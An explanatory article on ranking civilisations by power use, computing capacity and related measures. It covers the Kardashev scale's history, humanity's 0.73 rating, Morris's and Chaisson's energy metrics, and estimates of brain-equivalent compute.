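# Ranking civilisations and technologies by energy use and computing capacity

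## What does the Kardashev scale measure, and where does humanity stand on it?

The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by how much power they use. The Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and writers on the long-term future have since used it to measure technological progress. In its usual modern form, a Type I civilisation uses 10^16 watts, a Type II 10^26 watts and a Type III 10^36 watts. Humanity uses about 1.9 × 10^13 watts, which puts it at 0.73 on the scale. Related measures rank societies by energy use per person, or by how many calculations their machines perform per second or per joule, and some forecasts of growth driven by artificial intelligence are based on totals of this kind.

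### Energy, power, logarithms and FLOP

Energy, measured in joules, is what it takes to heat, lift or move something. Power is the energy used per unit of time, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. A 2,000-watt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 360,000 joules. An adult who eats about 2,100 kilocalories a day uses energy at an average rate of roughly 100 watts. Statisticians measure the energy use of countries in exajoules (EJ), each equal to 10^18 joules. Dividing a yearly total by the number of seconds in a year gives the average power.

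World energy totals usually refer to primary energy, which is energy as drawn from nature (fuel, sunlight, wind, uranium), before any is lost in conversion to electricity or motion. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*, explain that a coal plant loses about two-thirds of its fuel's energy as heat and a gas plant about half.

The scale is logarithmic because it covers powers ranging from that of a single machine to that of a galaxy. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the exponent that turns 10 into that number. For example, the logarithm of 1,000 is 3, because 10^3 is 1,000. Equal steps on a logarithmic scale represent equal ratios, so multiplying any quantity by ten (one order of magnitude) adds 1 to its logarithm, and doubling it adds about 0.30.

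Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. In *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, the electrical engineer Gurses (2026) reports that El Capitan, the supercomputer that led the world ranking through 2025, reached 1.81 × 10^18 FLOP/s on a standard test while using 29.7 million watts. At that rate, it would complete a job of 10^24 FLOP in a little over six days and perform about 61 billion operations per joule.

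### What Kardashev wanted to know in 1964

Kardashev's paper, "Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations", was about radio. According to the Space.com guide *The Kardashev scale*, most of its five pages are calculations of how powerful a signal would have to be for radio astronomers of the day to detect it. The three types of civilisation gave him a range of possible transmitters.

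The calculation itself is short. A transmitter that radiates equally in all directions spreads its power over an ever larger sphere, so a dish of area A at distance d collects only the fraction A/(4πd²). Kardashev, as Gurses explains, divided the received power by a noise energy of 100kT for each bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the noise temperature of the receiver. For a transmitter of power P the bit rate is then

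R = PA / (4πd² × 100kT).

Suppose a receiving dish has an area of 100,000 square metres and a noise temperature of 10 kelvin, and the sender is 10,000 light-years away. A transmitter using the whole output of the Sun could send about 26 billion bits per second. If humanity had put all the power it used in 1964 into the same broadcast, the rate would have been about one bit an hour.

Ćirković (2015), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, reprints the original definitions. Kardashev stated the powers in ergs per second, an erg being a ten-millionth of a joule. In watts they come to:

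- **Type I**, 4 × 10^12 W: a technological level "close to the level presently attained on the earth".
- **Type II**, 4 × 10^26 W: a civilisation "capable of harnessing the energy radiated by its own star", for example by building a Dyson sphere, a structure of collectors around the star.
- **Type III**, 4 × 10^37 W: a civilisation with "energy on the scale of its own galaxy".

The first figure was Kardashev's estimate of how much energy humanity was using at the time. The second is the output of the Sun, and the third is the output of a hundred billion Suns. He defended the two larger figures by assuming that energy use grows by 1% a year. At that rate, a society like ours would reach them within several thousand years.

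The writer Nick Nielsen went back to the original text for *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014). He notes that Kardashev expected Type II and Type III civilisations to transmit and Type I civilisations, including humanity, to listen. According to Universe Today, Kardashev suggested that CTA-102, a radio source of varying intensity, might be transmitting coded messages. Astronomers later recognised it as a quasar, the bright core of a distant galaxy.

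Kardashev called his estimates "unquestionably of no more than a tentative nature" and did not offer the types as a theory of progress. Ćirković reads the classification as a practical guide to what a search might find. On that reading, the scale ranks civilisations by how detectable they are. Power is a reasonable proxy for detectability, since a society with more power can broadcast a stronger signal. The 1964 definitions do not depend on whether power also tracks how advanced a civilisation is in any other sense.

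### How Type I came to mean a planet's sunlight

Humanity was at Type I in 1964 by Kardashev's own definition, and its power use has since grown nearly fivefold. Yet most accounts now say that humanity is still well short of Type I.

In *The Cosmic Connection* (1973), the American astronomer Carl Sagan complained that the gaps between the types were enormous, "a factor of about ten billion in each instance", and proposed decimals to fill them. Type 1.0 would be a civilisation using 10^16 watts for interstellar communication, Type 1.1 one using 10^17 watts, and so on. He put the humanity of his day at "something like Type 0.7".

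Sagan separated the types by equal factors of ten billion, but Kardashev's steps are larger and unequal. Kardashev's Type II uses a hundred trillion (10^14) times as much power as his Type I, and his Type III uses a hundred billion (10^11) times as much as his Type II. Equal steps of ten billion required a much higher Type I, and Sagan's figure of 10^16 watts is 2,500 times Kardashev's. Sagan gave no reason for it, but he may simply have divided a round number for a star's output, 10^26 watts, by ten billion. Ćirković judges that the decimal version agrees with Kardashev's estimates to within an order of magnitude, but that is true only of Type II, since Type III is off by a factor of 40 and Type I by a factor of 2,500.

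Sagan's rating of 0.7 for humanity corresponds to 10^13 watts, roughly all the power humanity used in 1973. So in practice he was counting total power, though his phrase "for interstellar communication" suggests counting only the transmitter's power.

Once Type I was set at 10^16 watts, sunlight was the obvious way to give it a physical meaning. The Earth intercepts about 1.74 × 10^17 watts from the Sun. But the sunlight definition seems to have appeared only about two decades after Sagan's book. According to Gurses, the oldest example Gray could find while preparing a 2020 restatement of the scale was in a 1994 text by the astronomer Guillermo Lemarchand. Lemarchand described Type I, in the same phrase, as close to present-day civilisation and as equal in energy to the sunlight falling on the Earth, although the two differ by a factor of about ten thousand.

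Nielsen collects several examples of this mixture in later books. George Basalla repeated Kardashev's figure for the Earth's consumption, then wrote that the Earth falls short of Type I because its inhabitants cannot capture all the sunlight that reaches it. David Lamb kept a figure near Kardashev's, 6.6 × 10^12 watts, but wrote that such a civilisation could restructure planets. In the physicist Michio Kaku's version, a Type I civilisation uses all the sunlight that strikes its planet and can perhaps also control earthquakes and the weather. Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022) attributes the new meaning to Kardashev himself, stating that he defined Type I as the planetary level, at 10^16 watts.

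Nielsen objects only to putting Kardashev's name on the later ideas, not to the ideas themselves. The objection has some practical merit because "Type I" can mean 4 × 10^12, 10^16 or 1.74 × 10^17 watts, depending on the author. The largest of these is more than 40,000 times the smallest, so a forecast that humanity will "reach Type I" by some date is meaningless unless the forecaster specifies which figure they mean.

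Gray's restatement removes the ambiguity by setting Type I at 10^16 watts, Type II at 10^26 and Type III at 10^36, whatever planet, star or galaxy a civilisation occupies. It also resolves a problem Nielsen raises with the words "its own star", which is that stars differ greatly in brightness. A civilisation that captures all the light of a star a thousand times fainter than the Sun is Type II by Kardashev's wording but about 1.76 on the fixed scale.

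Ćirković points out that most stars in the Milky Way are fainter than the Sun, and he argues that a milestone matters because of what it shows about a civilisation's abilities in its own surroundings. Building collectors around an entire star is much the same feat whether the star is bright or dim, but the fixed scale does not account for this. Its advantage is that anyone can compute a rating from a power in watts, which makes it better suited to comparisons and forecasts.

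### Working out humanity's number

The formula for the Kardashev index K, in Gray's form, is

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10,

with P in watts. Sagan usually gets the credit for it, though his book contains no equation. Ćirković writes it as 1 + (1/10) log10(P / 10^16 W), which is the same thing: dividing by 10^16 subtracts 16 from the logarithm, and adding 1 restores 10 of the 16. Subtracting 6 puts the zero of the scale at 10^6 watts, about the resting metabolism of ten thousand people. Dividing by 10 makes one unit of K a factor of ten billion in power.

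The main source for present-day figures is the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), a yearly compilation by the professional body for the energy industry. It puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at 600.3 EJ, of which fossil fuels provided 86%.

1. 600.3 EJ is 6.003 × 10^20 joules.
2. A year has 31,536,000 seconds. Dividing gives an average power of 1.90 × 10^13 watts.
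3. The logarithm of 1.90 × 10^13 is 13 plus the logarithm of 1.90, or 13.28.
4. Subtracting 6 leaves 7.28.
5. Dividing by 10 gives 0.728, which rounds to 0.73.

Gurses arrives at the same value from the same total. The table sets it beside other powers.

| | Power (W) | K |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan supercomputer | 3.0 × 10^7 | 0.15 |
| World's data centres, 2025 | 1.3 × 10^11 | 0.51 |
| Kardashev's own Type I (Earth in 1964) | 4 × 10^12 | 0.66 |
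| Humanity, 2025 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 0.73 |
| Type I | 10^16 | 1.00 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.74 × 10^17 | 1.12 |
| Type II | 10^26 | 2.00 |
| Kardashev's own Type II (the Sun) | 4 × 10^26 | 2.06 |
| Type III | 10^36 | 3.00 |
| Kardashev's own Type III | 4 × 10^37 | 3.16 |

Humanity scores 0.73 but has only 0.19% of Type I's power, and would have to multiply its power by about 525 to reach Type I. A civilisation with 73% of Type I's power would score 0.99. Even a small share of humanity's power gives a fairly high score. Gurses estimates that the data centres in the table drew about 130 billion watts of primary energy in 2025, or 0.7% of humanity's total, which gives them a score of 0.51 on their own.

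Doubling power use adds 0.03 (a tenth of log₁₀ 2) to K. Humanity therefore needs about nine more doublings to reach Type I, and the ninth would add as much power as humanity was using before it. Increases that matter a great deal in practice barely change K. From 2015 to 2025, the world's yearly energy supply rose by 76.5 EJ, more than all of Europe used in 2025, and K rose from 0.722 to 0.728.

### What counts as energy used

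The 600.3 EJ figure depends on accounting rules, which statisticians have recently changed. A coal plant's contribution to primary energy is the heat content of its coal, about three times the electricity it delivers. Electricity generated without fuel, such as solar power, has no fuel heat to measure, so statisticians have to decide what to count.

The direct method (technically called "physical energy content") counts solar, wind and hydroelectric power as the electricity they produce. The substitution method counts them as the fuel a conventional power station would have burned to produce the same electricity, which multiplies their output by about 2.5. In Ritchie and Rosado's example, 100 terawatt-hours of electricity from coal counts as about 300 terawatt-hours of primary energy under either method. The same amount from solar panels counts as 100 under the direct method and 250 under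 substitution. Nuclear power counts for less under substitution, 250 rather than about 300, because the direct method counts the reactor's heat and assumes a lower efficiency for turning it into electricity.

The Energy Institute switched from the substitution method to the direct method in 2025 and, as Ritchie and Rosado note, applied the change to its entire historical series. Its estimate of world energy use in 2021 was 595 EJ under the old method and is 560 EJ in the current edition, though ordinary data revisions may explain part of the difference. This lowers K for 2021 from 0.728 to 0.725, or from 0.73 to 0.72 when rounded to two decimals, although nothing physical changed.

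For 2025 the adjustment can only be approximate. Hydroelectric plants supplied 16 EJ, and solar and wind each supplied roughly 10 EJ. Multiplying these figures by 2.5 adds about 54 EJ, and recounting nuclear power subtracts about 5 EJ, for a total of around 650 EJ.

The total under either method leaves out traditional biomass and food, because the Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels and modern renewables. Traditional biomass is the wood, dung and crop waste that households gather and burn for cooking and heat. Nobody meters it, so any figure is rough, and the 40 EJ in the table below is only an assumed value for the arithmetic. Food adds about 26 EJ a year, because 8.2 billion people using 100 watts each use 0.8 trillion watts in total.

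A stricter count could instead include only useful energy. Ember, a think tank and partner in the Review, writes in the foreword that two-thirds of global energy supply is wasted as heat. Counting only the remaining third would leave about 200 EJ.

| What the total includes | EJ in 2025 | K |
|---|---|---|
| Traded energy, direct method | 600 | 0.728 |
| Traded energy, substitution method | about 650 | 0.731 |
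| Direct method plus food | about 626 | 0.730 |
| Direct method plus 40 EJ of traditional biomass | about 640 | 0.731 |
| Substitution method plus food and biomass | about 716 | 0.736 |
| Useful energy only | about 200 | 0.680 |

The total has to change by 26% to move K by 0.01. The most inclusive count in the table is more than three and a half times the strictest, but their K values differ by less than 0.06, so the choice of convention hardly affects humanity's place on the scale. It matters much more for growth rates. A series that changed method partway through would show a jump of several per cent in a single year, larger than the 1.7% by which the world's energy supply actually grew in 2025.

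## How else have societies been ranked by energy, matter and information?

Humanity uses 1.9 × 10^13 watts, or about 2,300 watts for each of its 8.2 billion people. The Kardashev index doesn't account for population, so a world with twice as many people, each using half as much power, would have the same K. Some other rankings divide energy by population or mass. Others count stored information, people or buildings instead of energy, and one ranks societies by how small an object they can manipulate.

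### Energy per person

In 1943, two decades before Kardashev's paper, the American anthropologist Leslie White proposed that culture advances with the energy people harness. The encyclopaedia article *Culture and Energy Usage* credits him with the first full energy theory in the social sciences, after partial steps by two British archaeologists. *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979) quotes White's 1949 wording of his law, which holds that, other things being equal, culture evolves as the energy harnessed per head each year increases, or as tools use that energy more efficiently. White shortened this to E × T → C, where E is energy per head, T the tools' efficiency and C the level of culture. He considered energy more important than tools, writing that it is "energy that, at bottom, carries the culture process onward and upward".

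By this rule, a society that burns three units of fuel per head in open fires ranks equal to one that gets the same heat from one unit in good stoves. Counting energy alone would put the first far ahead. But C has no unit, and T is hard to measure for a whole society, so most of White's successors have counted only E.

Marshall Sahlins, a former student of White's, objected that early farming had not raised energy per head, because the human body was still the main source of mechanical power. Whether he was right depends on what counts as harnessed energy. In *Social Development* (2010), the archaeologist and historian Ian Morris counts everything people capture: food, animal feed, fuel, wind and water power, and the raw materials of houses, clothes and tools. He measures this in kilocalories per person per day, and 1,000 kilocalories per day equals a steady 48 watts.

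Morris compares "West" and "East", meaning the societies descended from the first farmers of south-west Asia and of China. At each date he takes only the most developed region, which he calls the core. These are some of his Western figures:

| Date | Western core | kcal per person per day | Watts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | South-west Asia (foragers) | 4,000 | 190 |
| 5000 BCE | South-west Asia (early farmers) | 8,000 | 390 |
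| 1000 BCE | Egypt | 20,000 | 970 |
| 100 CE | Central Mediterranean (Roman Empire) | 31,000 | 1,500 |
| 1000 CE | Mediterranean basin | 26,000 | 1,300 |
| 1800 | France and Britain | 38,000 | 1,800 |
| 1900 | North-west Europe and the United States | 92,000 | 4,500 |
| 2000 | United States | 230,000 | 11,000 |

On this wider count, energy per head doubled between the last foragers of the Ice Age and the farmers of 5000 BCE, which supports White over Sahlins. The West took about sixteen centuries to surpass the Roman level. Today's world average of 2,300 watts, or about 48,000 kilocalories a day, falls between the Western core's values for 1800 and 1900, even though it excludes food and gathered firewood.

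### How good are Morris's numbers?

Morris started from a 1971 diagram by the geoscientist Earl Cook that gave rough energy use for six stages of society. He began with the best-documented period, working back from 2000 to 1700, then turned to the classical Mediterranean and the Ice Age foragers before filling the gaps. For early periods he combined excavated crops and tools with the known yields of similar farming in modern times, and he checked some results against pollution preserved in ice cores and peat bogs. He admits that this "calls for constant guesswork".

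Morris's estimates still involve guesswork as late as 1800. Of the 38,000 kilocalories he gives for that year, he attributes 7,000 to fossil fuels, 6,000 to food and feed, and 25,000 to wood and other biomass. Peasants mostly gathered and used this biomass, about two-thirds of the total, without keeping records.

Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, reports that his own figures were repeatedly close to Cook's, although Cook had named no sources. Morris had used Cook's figures to set the normal range for each kind of society, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. The broad pattern is much more reliable than any single figure. Nobody doubts that an American in 2000 used several times as much energy as a Roman, but a gap of 10% between two ancient societies could easily be an error.

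Morris's index of social development measures a society's ability to get things done. Its four traits are energy capture, organisation (measured by the size of the largest city), war-making capacity and information technology. For each trait, whichever of East and West ranked higher in 2000 gets the maximum of 250 points, and other scores are set in proportion. In energy capture, the American core gets 250 points for 230,000 kilocalories, Japan gets 113 for 104,000, and the West of 1800 gets 41.

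Morris considered using energy alone, since the other three traits are ways of using it, and found that the curve would look much the same for most of history. He kept all four traits because they grew at very different rates in the twentieth century. Energy per head in the Western core rose two and a half times, while by his estimates city size rose fourfold, war-making capacity fiftyfold and information technology eightyfold.

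The traits have equal weight only in 2000. Before industrialisation, war-making and information technology were at such small fractions of their modern levels that they added almost nothing to the score, while energy still added tens of points. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz (2011), in *How Big Should Historians Think?*, notes that energy makes up 75–90% of the total at most pre-industrial dates. In 1800, the West's energy lead of about 6% is worth some two points, over four times what the West gains for all its military progress from 3000 BCE to the age of Napoleon.

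Thomas Currie (2014), in *Developing Scales of Development*, makes the same criticism but thinks Morris's broad findings survive. Morris had shown that taking logarithms of the scores before adding them, which reduces the dominance of energy, leaves the pattern almost unchanged. Currie adds that city populations, probably the best-measured of the four traits, show the lead passing between East and West in roughly the same way. He is less sure how to interpret Morris's error tests, which raise and lower the scores by 10% and 20%, because nobody knows how large the true errors are. He also points out that Morris set some military scores by comparing East and West directly, so the index partly depends on a judgement about the comparison it is used to make.

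Pomeranz's deeper objection is to the word "development". He accepts that the 43-fold gap in energy use between the United States and Bangladesh reflects a real difference in what the two societies can do. But Canada uses about twice as much energy per head as Japan, and North Korea almost twice as much as the Philippines. Climate, diet, heavy industry and inefficiency can all produce gaps of that size. He would call Morris's index a measure of power instead, because a society can have a large effect on its surroundings without having lasting control over them.

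Morris replies to such worries that a higher score does not show whether people are worthier or happier. This answers the moral objection but not the one about Canada and Japan. Energy per head is enough to separate societies that differ tenfold, but when the difference is only twofold, an observer also needs to know what the energy does, which White's T was meant to measure.

### Energy per unit of mass

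A star uses far more energy than any living thing, so total power is a poor guide to complexity. In *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2011) therefore divides the energy flowing through a system each second by the system's mass. He expresses the result in ergs per second per gram, a unit equal to a ten-thousandth of a watt per kilogram.

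The Sun releases 4 × 10^33 ergs per second and has a mass of 2 × 10^33 grams, so it releases 2 ergs per second per gram. For society, Chaisson uses figures of 18 trillion watts and nearly seven billion people, or about 2,600 watts per person. At 50 kilograms per person, that is roughly 50 watts per kilogram, or 500,000 ergs per second per gram.

Chaisson argues that the measure rises with complexity through cosmic, biological and cultural evolution, and his averages for galaxies, stars, plants, animals and societies rise in that order. In *Reexamining "Free Energy Rate Density" as a Complexity Metric*, the physician Ken Solis (2023) collects cases from Chaisson's earlier book, *Cosmic Evolution*, that fit this argument poorly. The table ranks both sets of values together.

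| System | Ergs per second per gram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.5 |
| Sun | 2 |
| Plants, average | 900 |
| Star of ten solar masses, late in life | 4,000 |
| Animals, average | 40,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| Human society | 500,000 |
| *E. coli* bacterium | 1,000,000 |
| Active soil bacterium | 10,000,000 |
| Pentium II computer chip (1990s) | 100,000,000,000 |

On Chaisson's measure, a gut bacterium outranks both the brain and civilisation, and a dying star outranks the average plant. Chaisson treats such cases as outliers from a general trend, and explains the soil bacterium's figure partly by its long dormant periods. Solis answers that *E. coli* forms no spores and still scores a million. Chaisson accepts the chip's ranking and says it is more complex than a brain, though not more sentient. Solis considers this circular, because the measure being tested is the only evidence that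 the chip is more complex. He also notes that Chaisson's values count all the energy used, including waste heat, so an inefficient machine scores higher than an efficient one doing the same work.

Another weakness of the value for society is that Chaisson divides the energy flow by the mass of human bodies alone, although most of the energy flows through engines, furnaces and buildings. His reason is that the energy flowing through the human group is what matters. By one estimate, everything humans have built weighs 30 trillion tonnes. Dividing by that mass instead would cut society's score from 500,000 to about 6, far below a plant's.

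If only body mass is counted in the denominator, the measure is energy use per person divided by body weight. Morris's later paper adopts Chaisson's units and gives about 2 million for today's richest economies, which is his figure of 230,000 kilocalories per person per day divided by a body weight of 50 kilograms. The change of unit therefore adds nothing to energy use per person for ranking human societies.

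### Stored information, population and built mass

In his 1973 book, which introduced the decimal Kardashev types, Sagan also used letters to rank societies by how much information they store. A stood for 10^6 bits, B for 10^7, and so on. He estimated from the holdings of great libraries that humanity stored 10^14 or 10^15 bits. He rated humanity "0.7 H" for power and information together, although by his own definition 10^14 bits is I and 10^15 is J.

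Gray's 2020 restatement of the Kardashev scale replaces the letters with a number like K and adds two more scales built the same way.

| Scale | Formula | Humanity in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Information, I in bits | (log10 I − 6) / 10 | about 1.5 |
| Population, N | (log10 N) / 10 | 0.99 |
| Mass of constructions, C in tonnes | (log10 C − 6) / 10 | 0.75 |

Humanity's K in the same year was 0.72. Each scale's starting point and units are conventions, so comparing scores across scales is meaningless, and these scores don't show that humanity is twice as advanced in information as in energy. If Gray had weighed buildings in kilograms, the last score would be 1.05. A score can still track change over time on its own scale.

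Gray offers no theory of how the four quantities are related. Jiang and Das (2025), in *From Earthbound to Stars*, combine them into a single Civilization Development Index. Any such index needs a rule for how much extra storage makes up for a given loss of power, and that rule can't be derived from physics.

Counting the bits is also difficult. Gray reached his value of 1.5 by taking an estimate of 10^18 bits for the late 1990s and assuming 50% growth a year. Growth of 1% a year would have given 1.2. Another researcher estimated that books and other publications held 10^17 bits in 1998, or 10^25 with computers included. The two estimates differ by 0.8 on Gray's scale.

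Martin Hilbert and Priscila López made a far more careful count in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011). They added up the capacity of about 60 kinds of analogue and digital technology, from paper and vinyl to hard disks, for 1986 to 2007. To make different media comparable, they measured the contents in bytes after the best available compression. In 2007 the world could store 2.9 × 10^20 bytes, or 2.3 × 10^21 bits, which is 1.54 on Gray's scale. This amount already exceeds Gray's faster projection for 2015, but it is thousands of times smaller than the higher estimate for 1998.

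They also estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007. Computing capacity had grown by 58% a year and storage capacity by 23%. At those rates, computing capacity doubles in about a year and a half and storage capacity in a little over three years. Jiang and Das now give the world's yearly data in zettabytes (10^21 bytes), though the amount of data generated differs from the amount kept.

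Bits and instructions measure how much a society's machines could store and compute, much as watts measure the energy available to it. They give little indication of what the machines hold or whether they are in use. A disk full of duplicate holiday videos counts as much as one full of scientific results, and an idle processor counts as much as a busy one.

### Control of small things

In *Impossibility* (1998), the cosmologist John Barrow proposed ranking civilisations in levels according to the smallest things they can control. He observed that humans had found that extending their control to smaller and smaller things took fewer resources than extending it to larger ones.

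| Barrow's level | What a society can manipulate | Rough size in metres |
|---|---|---|
| I-minus | Objects of its members' own size | 1 |
| II-minus | Genes and living tissue | 10^−7 |
| III-minus | Molecules | 10^−9 |
| IV-minus | Individual atoms | 10^−10 |
| V-minus | Atomic nuclei | 10^−15 |
| VI-minus | Elementary particles | 10^−18 |
| Omega-minus | The structure of space and time | 10^−35 |

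These levels reflect progress that barely changes K. Since 1900, people have learned to edit genes, place single atoms and split nuclei, but humanity's K has risen only from about 0.61 to 0.73.

What counts as reaching a level is less clear. The first nuclear reactor ran in 1942, three decades before biologists first spliced genes and nearly five decades before physicists at IBM spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms. If running a reactor counts as manipulating nuclei, humanity reached V-minus before II-minus. A stricter reading would exclude it, because a reactor only sets off a reaction among nuclei, and nobody yet builds with them as chemists build with molecules. Barrow's scale has no unit for deciding between these readings, and a single laboratory demonstration may be weak evidence of what a whole society can do.

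The philosopher Clément Vidal, in *The Beginning and the End* (2014), uses Barrow's levels as a second axis beside Kardashev's types. A civilisation has two ratings, one for how much energy it uses and one for how finely it can control matter. Humanity would be at 0.73 on Kardashev's scale and between III-minus and V-minus on Barrow's, depending on how the levels are read. Vidal was most interested in a civilisation rated Type II and Omega-minus, which would run on the power of a star and engineer spacetime. He suggested that it might gather around a black hole, where matter and energy reach their greatest density.

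Ćirković values power as a simple way to describe a vast range of possible civilisations, and adding a second scale loses some of that simplicity. With two scales, one civilisation ranks above another only if it rates at least as high on both. A society with enormous power stations and crude chemistry has no clear rank relative to one with modest power and atomic-scale factories, unless someone decides how many watts to count as equal to working with matter one step smaller. Gurses's 2026 index combines the two scales into a single number.

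## How much computation can a given amount of power support?

A computer's speed is its power multiplied by its computing efficiency. A civilisation also spends energy on heating, transport and industry, so its total needs one more factor, the share of power that goes to computing:

C = f × P × η

Here C is operations per second, P is total power in watts, f is the share of that power used for computing, and η (eta) is computing efficiency in operations per joule. Multiplying P, f or η by ten multiplies C by ten, so ten times as many power stations would raise C as much as chips that are ten times as efficient.

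### Sharma's Cognitive Kardashev Scale

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses this relation to calculate how much computing each of Kardashev's types could support. The hardest factor to choose is η, because it depends heavily on the precision of the arithmetic. By Sharma's figures, Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from 2024, peaks at about 4 × 10^12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers and 4 × 10^13 on 4-bit numbers. The supercomputer El Capitan achieves about 6 × 10^10 in its standard test, which uses 64-bit numbers. Each operation counts as one FLOP, although a 64-bit multiplication takes far more work than a 4-bit one. Sharma sets η at 10^12 FLOP per joule, a quarter of the B200's 16-bit peak, because real workloads also lose energy to moving data, cooling and idle hardware.

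To make the results easier to picture, Sharma converts them into brain-equivalents by dividing by 10^16 FLOP/s, a mid-range estimate of one human brain's processing rate. Sharma treats this as a rough comparison and does not claim that silicon running at 10^16 FLOP/s would reproduce a mind.

If all of humanity's power went to computing (f = 1), 2 × 10^13 watts at 10^12 FLOP per joule would give 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, or about two billion brain-equivalents.

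| Civilisation | Power (W) | FLOP/s | Brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, 2025 | 2.0 × 10^13 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 2 billion |
| Type I | 10^16 | 10^28 | 1 trillion |
| Type II (the Sun's actual output) | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^38 | 3.8 × 10^22 |

A Type I civilisation that used 1% of its power for computing would have ten billion brain-equivalents, slightly more than one for every person alive today.

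The figure for humanity is somewhat too high even on Sharma's own assumptions. The efficiency of 10^12 is per joule of electricity, but the 2 × 10^13 watts are primary energy. Gurses estimates that today's mix of power stations needs 2.3 joules of primary energy to deliver one joule of electricity. Turning all of humanity's energy into electricity at that rate would support about 0.9 billion brain-equivalents. Doing so would also take several billion chips like the B200, each drawing about a kilowatt, and the relation assumes that these chips already exist.

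Actual computing uses a tiny share of the world's energy. Data centres consumed about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 billion watts, or 0.24% of primary energy. Gurses gives a higher figure of 0.7% for 2025, mainly because it includes the fuel burned to generate the electricity, which alone came to 0.29%.

Most of that electricity went to streaming video, processing payments and running ordinary business software. Sharma guesses that AI-type work made up 5–30% of the computing and, after subtracting overheads such as cooling, estimates 1.8 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or roughly 180,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents. Sharma writes elsewhere in the paper that the Earth already supplies tens of millions of brain-equivalents, but that many would take about 1% of all primary energy, four times what all data centres used in 2024.

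Sharma concludes that physical capacity does not limit machine cognition today. The figures support this for energy, though a shortage of chips, power lines or money could stop growth long before energy ran out. Shiller (2026) reaches a similar view in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, which forecasts how many AI systems with mind-like traits will exist by 2050. Shiller expects enough compute for most purposes and thinks the number of such systems will depend more on demand for them.

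Sharma puts the combined uncertainty at up to a factor of 100 in either direction, so the two billion could be as low as 20 million or as high as 200 billion. The projections for 2035 are even less certain, and Sharma uses inconsistent values for one of their main inputs, computing efficiency. The "Current" scenario extends the recent growth in the compute used to train the largest AI models. In a chart of capacity per person, Sharma gives this scenario an efficiency of 10^13 FLOP per joule, attributing a tenfold gain to better hardware and the rest of the growth to more chips and longer training runs. In a later calculation, Sharma assumes that the energy used for training will grow 100 to 1,000 times and finds that efficiency would have to reach about 10^14 FLOP per joule. One brain-equivalent for each of ten billion people would take half of humanity's present energy use at the lower efficiency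 and 5% at the higher. The paper's two faster scenarios contain similar discrepancies.

### Where the brain estimates come from

Neurons do not perform floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can measure a brain's FLOP/s directly. Anyone estimating it has to decide which events in the brain matter and how many FLOP a computer would need to model each one.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates how much compute would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His preferred method counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second on average, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. He allows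 1 to 100 FLOP for the effects of each signal, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith also considers scaling up from parts of the brain that engineers can partly imitate, such as the retina and the visual cortex. He gives this method less weight because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and the visual cortex's function is unclear. Another method starts from the brain's energy use, and another from the rate at which its parts communicate. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the task, and he gives less than a 10% chance that it requires more than 10^21.

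*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) summarises two estimates the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 2005 of the computation needed to simulate the brain. He estimated that simulating every synapse would take 10^19 calculations per second, based on 10^16 synaptic events per second and 1,000 calculations for each. But he thought 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to reproduce what each brain region does, because modelling a region's function takes far less computation than modelling all its parts.

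Estimates for copying a brain's mechanisms vary even more. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites a 2008 review by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in which the requirement ranges from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. Researchers still do not know how much biological detail a faithful copy would need.

Sharma's range of 10^15 to 10^17 is narrow by comparison. Its low end counts only the signals that cross synapses. The estimate rises by orders of magnitude if it also includes processing in dendrites (the branches on which neurons receive signals), slower chemical signalling, and the activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. This table compares each estimate with the 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s that Sharma calculates humanity's entire energy supply could support.

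| Estimate | FLOP/s per brain | Brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of main range | 10^13 | 2 trillion |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 20 billion |
| Sharma's central value; Kurzweil, function only | 10^16 | 2 billion |
| Carlsmith, high end of main range | 10^17 | 200 million |
| Kurzweil, every synapse | 10^19 | 2 million |
| Carlsmith, unlikely to need more | 10^21 | 20,000 |
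| Sandberg and Bostrom, most detailed | 10^30 | 0.00002 |

Much of the disagreement is about what the computer has to achieve. Matching a person's performance at tasks may take little compute, because an efficient program need not work the way a brain does. Simulating the brain molecule by molecule, however, could take more compute than all of humanity's power would support. The relevant estimates for comparing AI hardware with people are those for matching task performance, and they still span four orders of magnitude.

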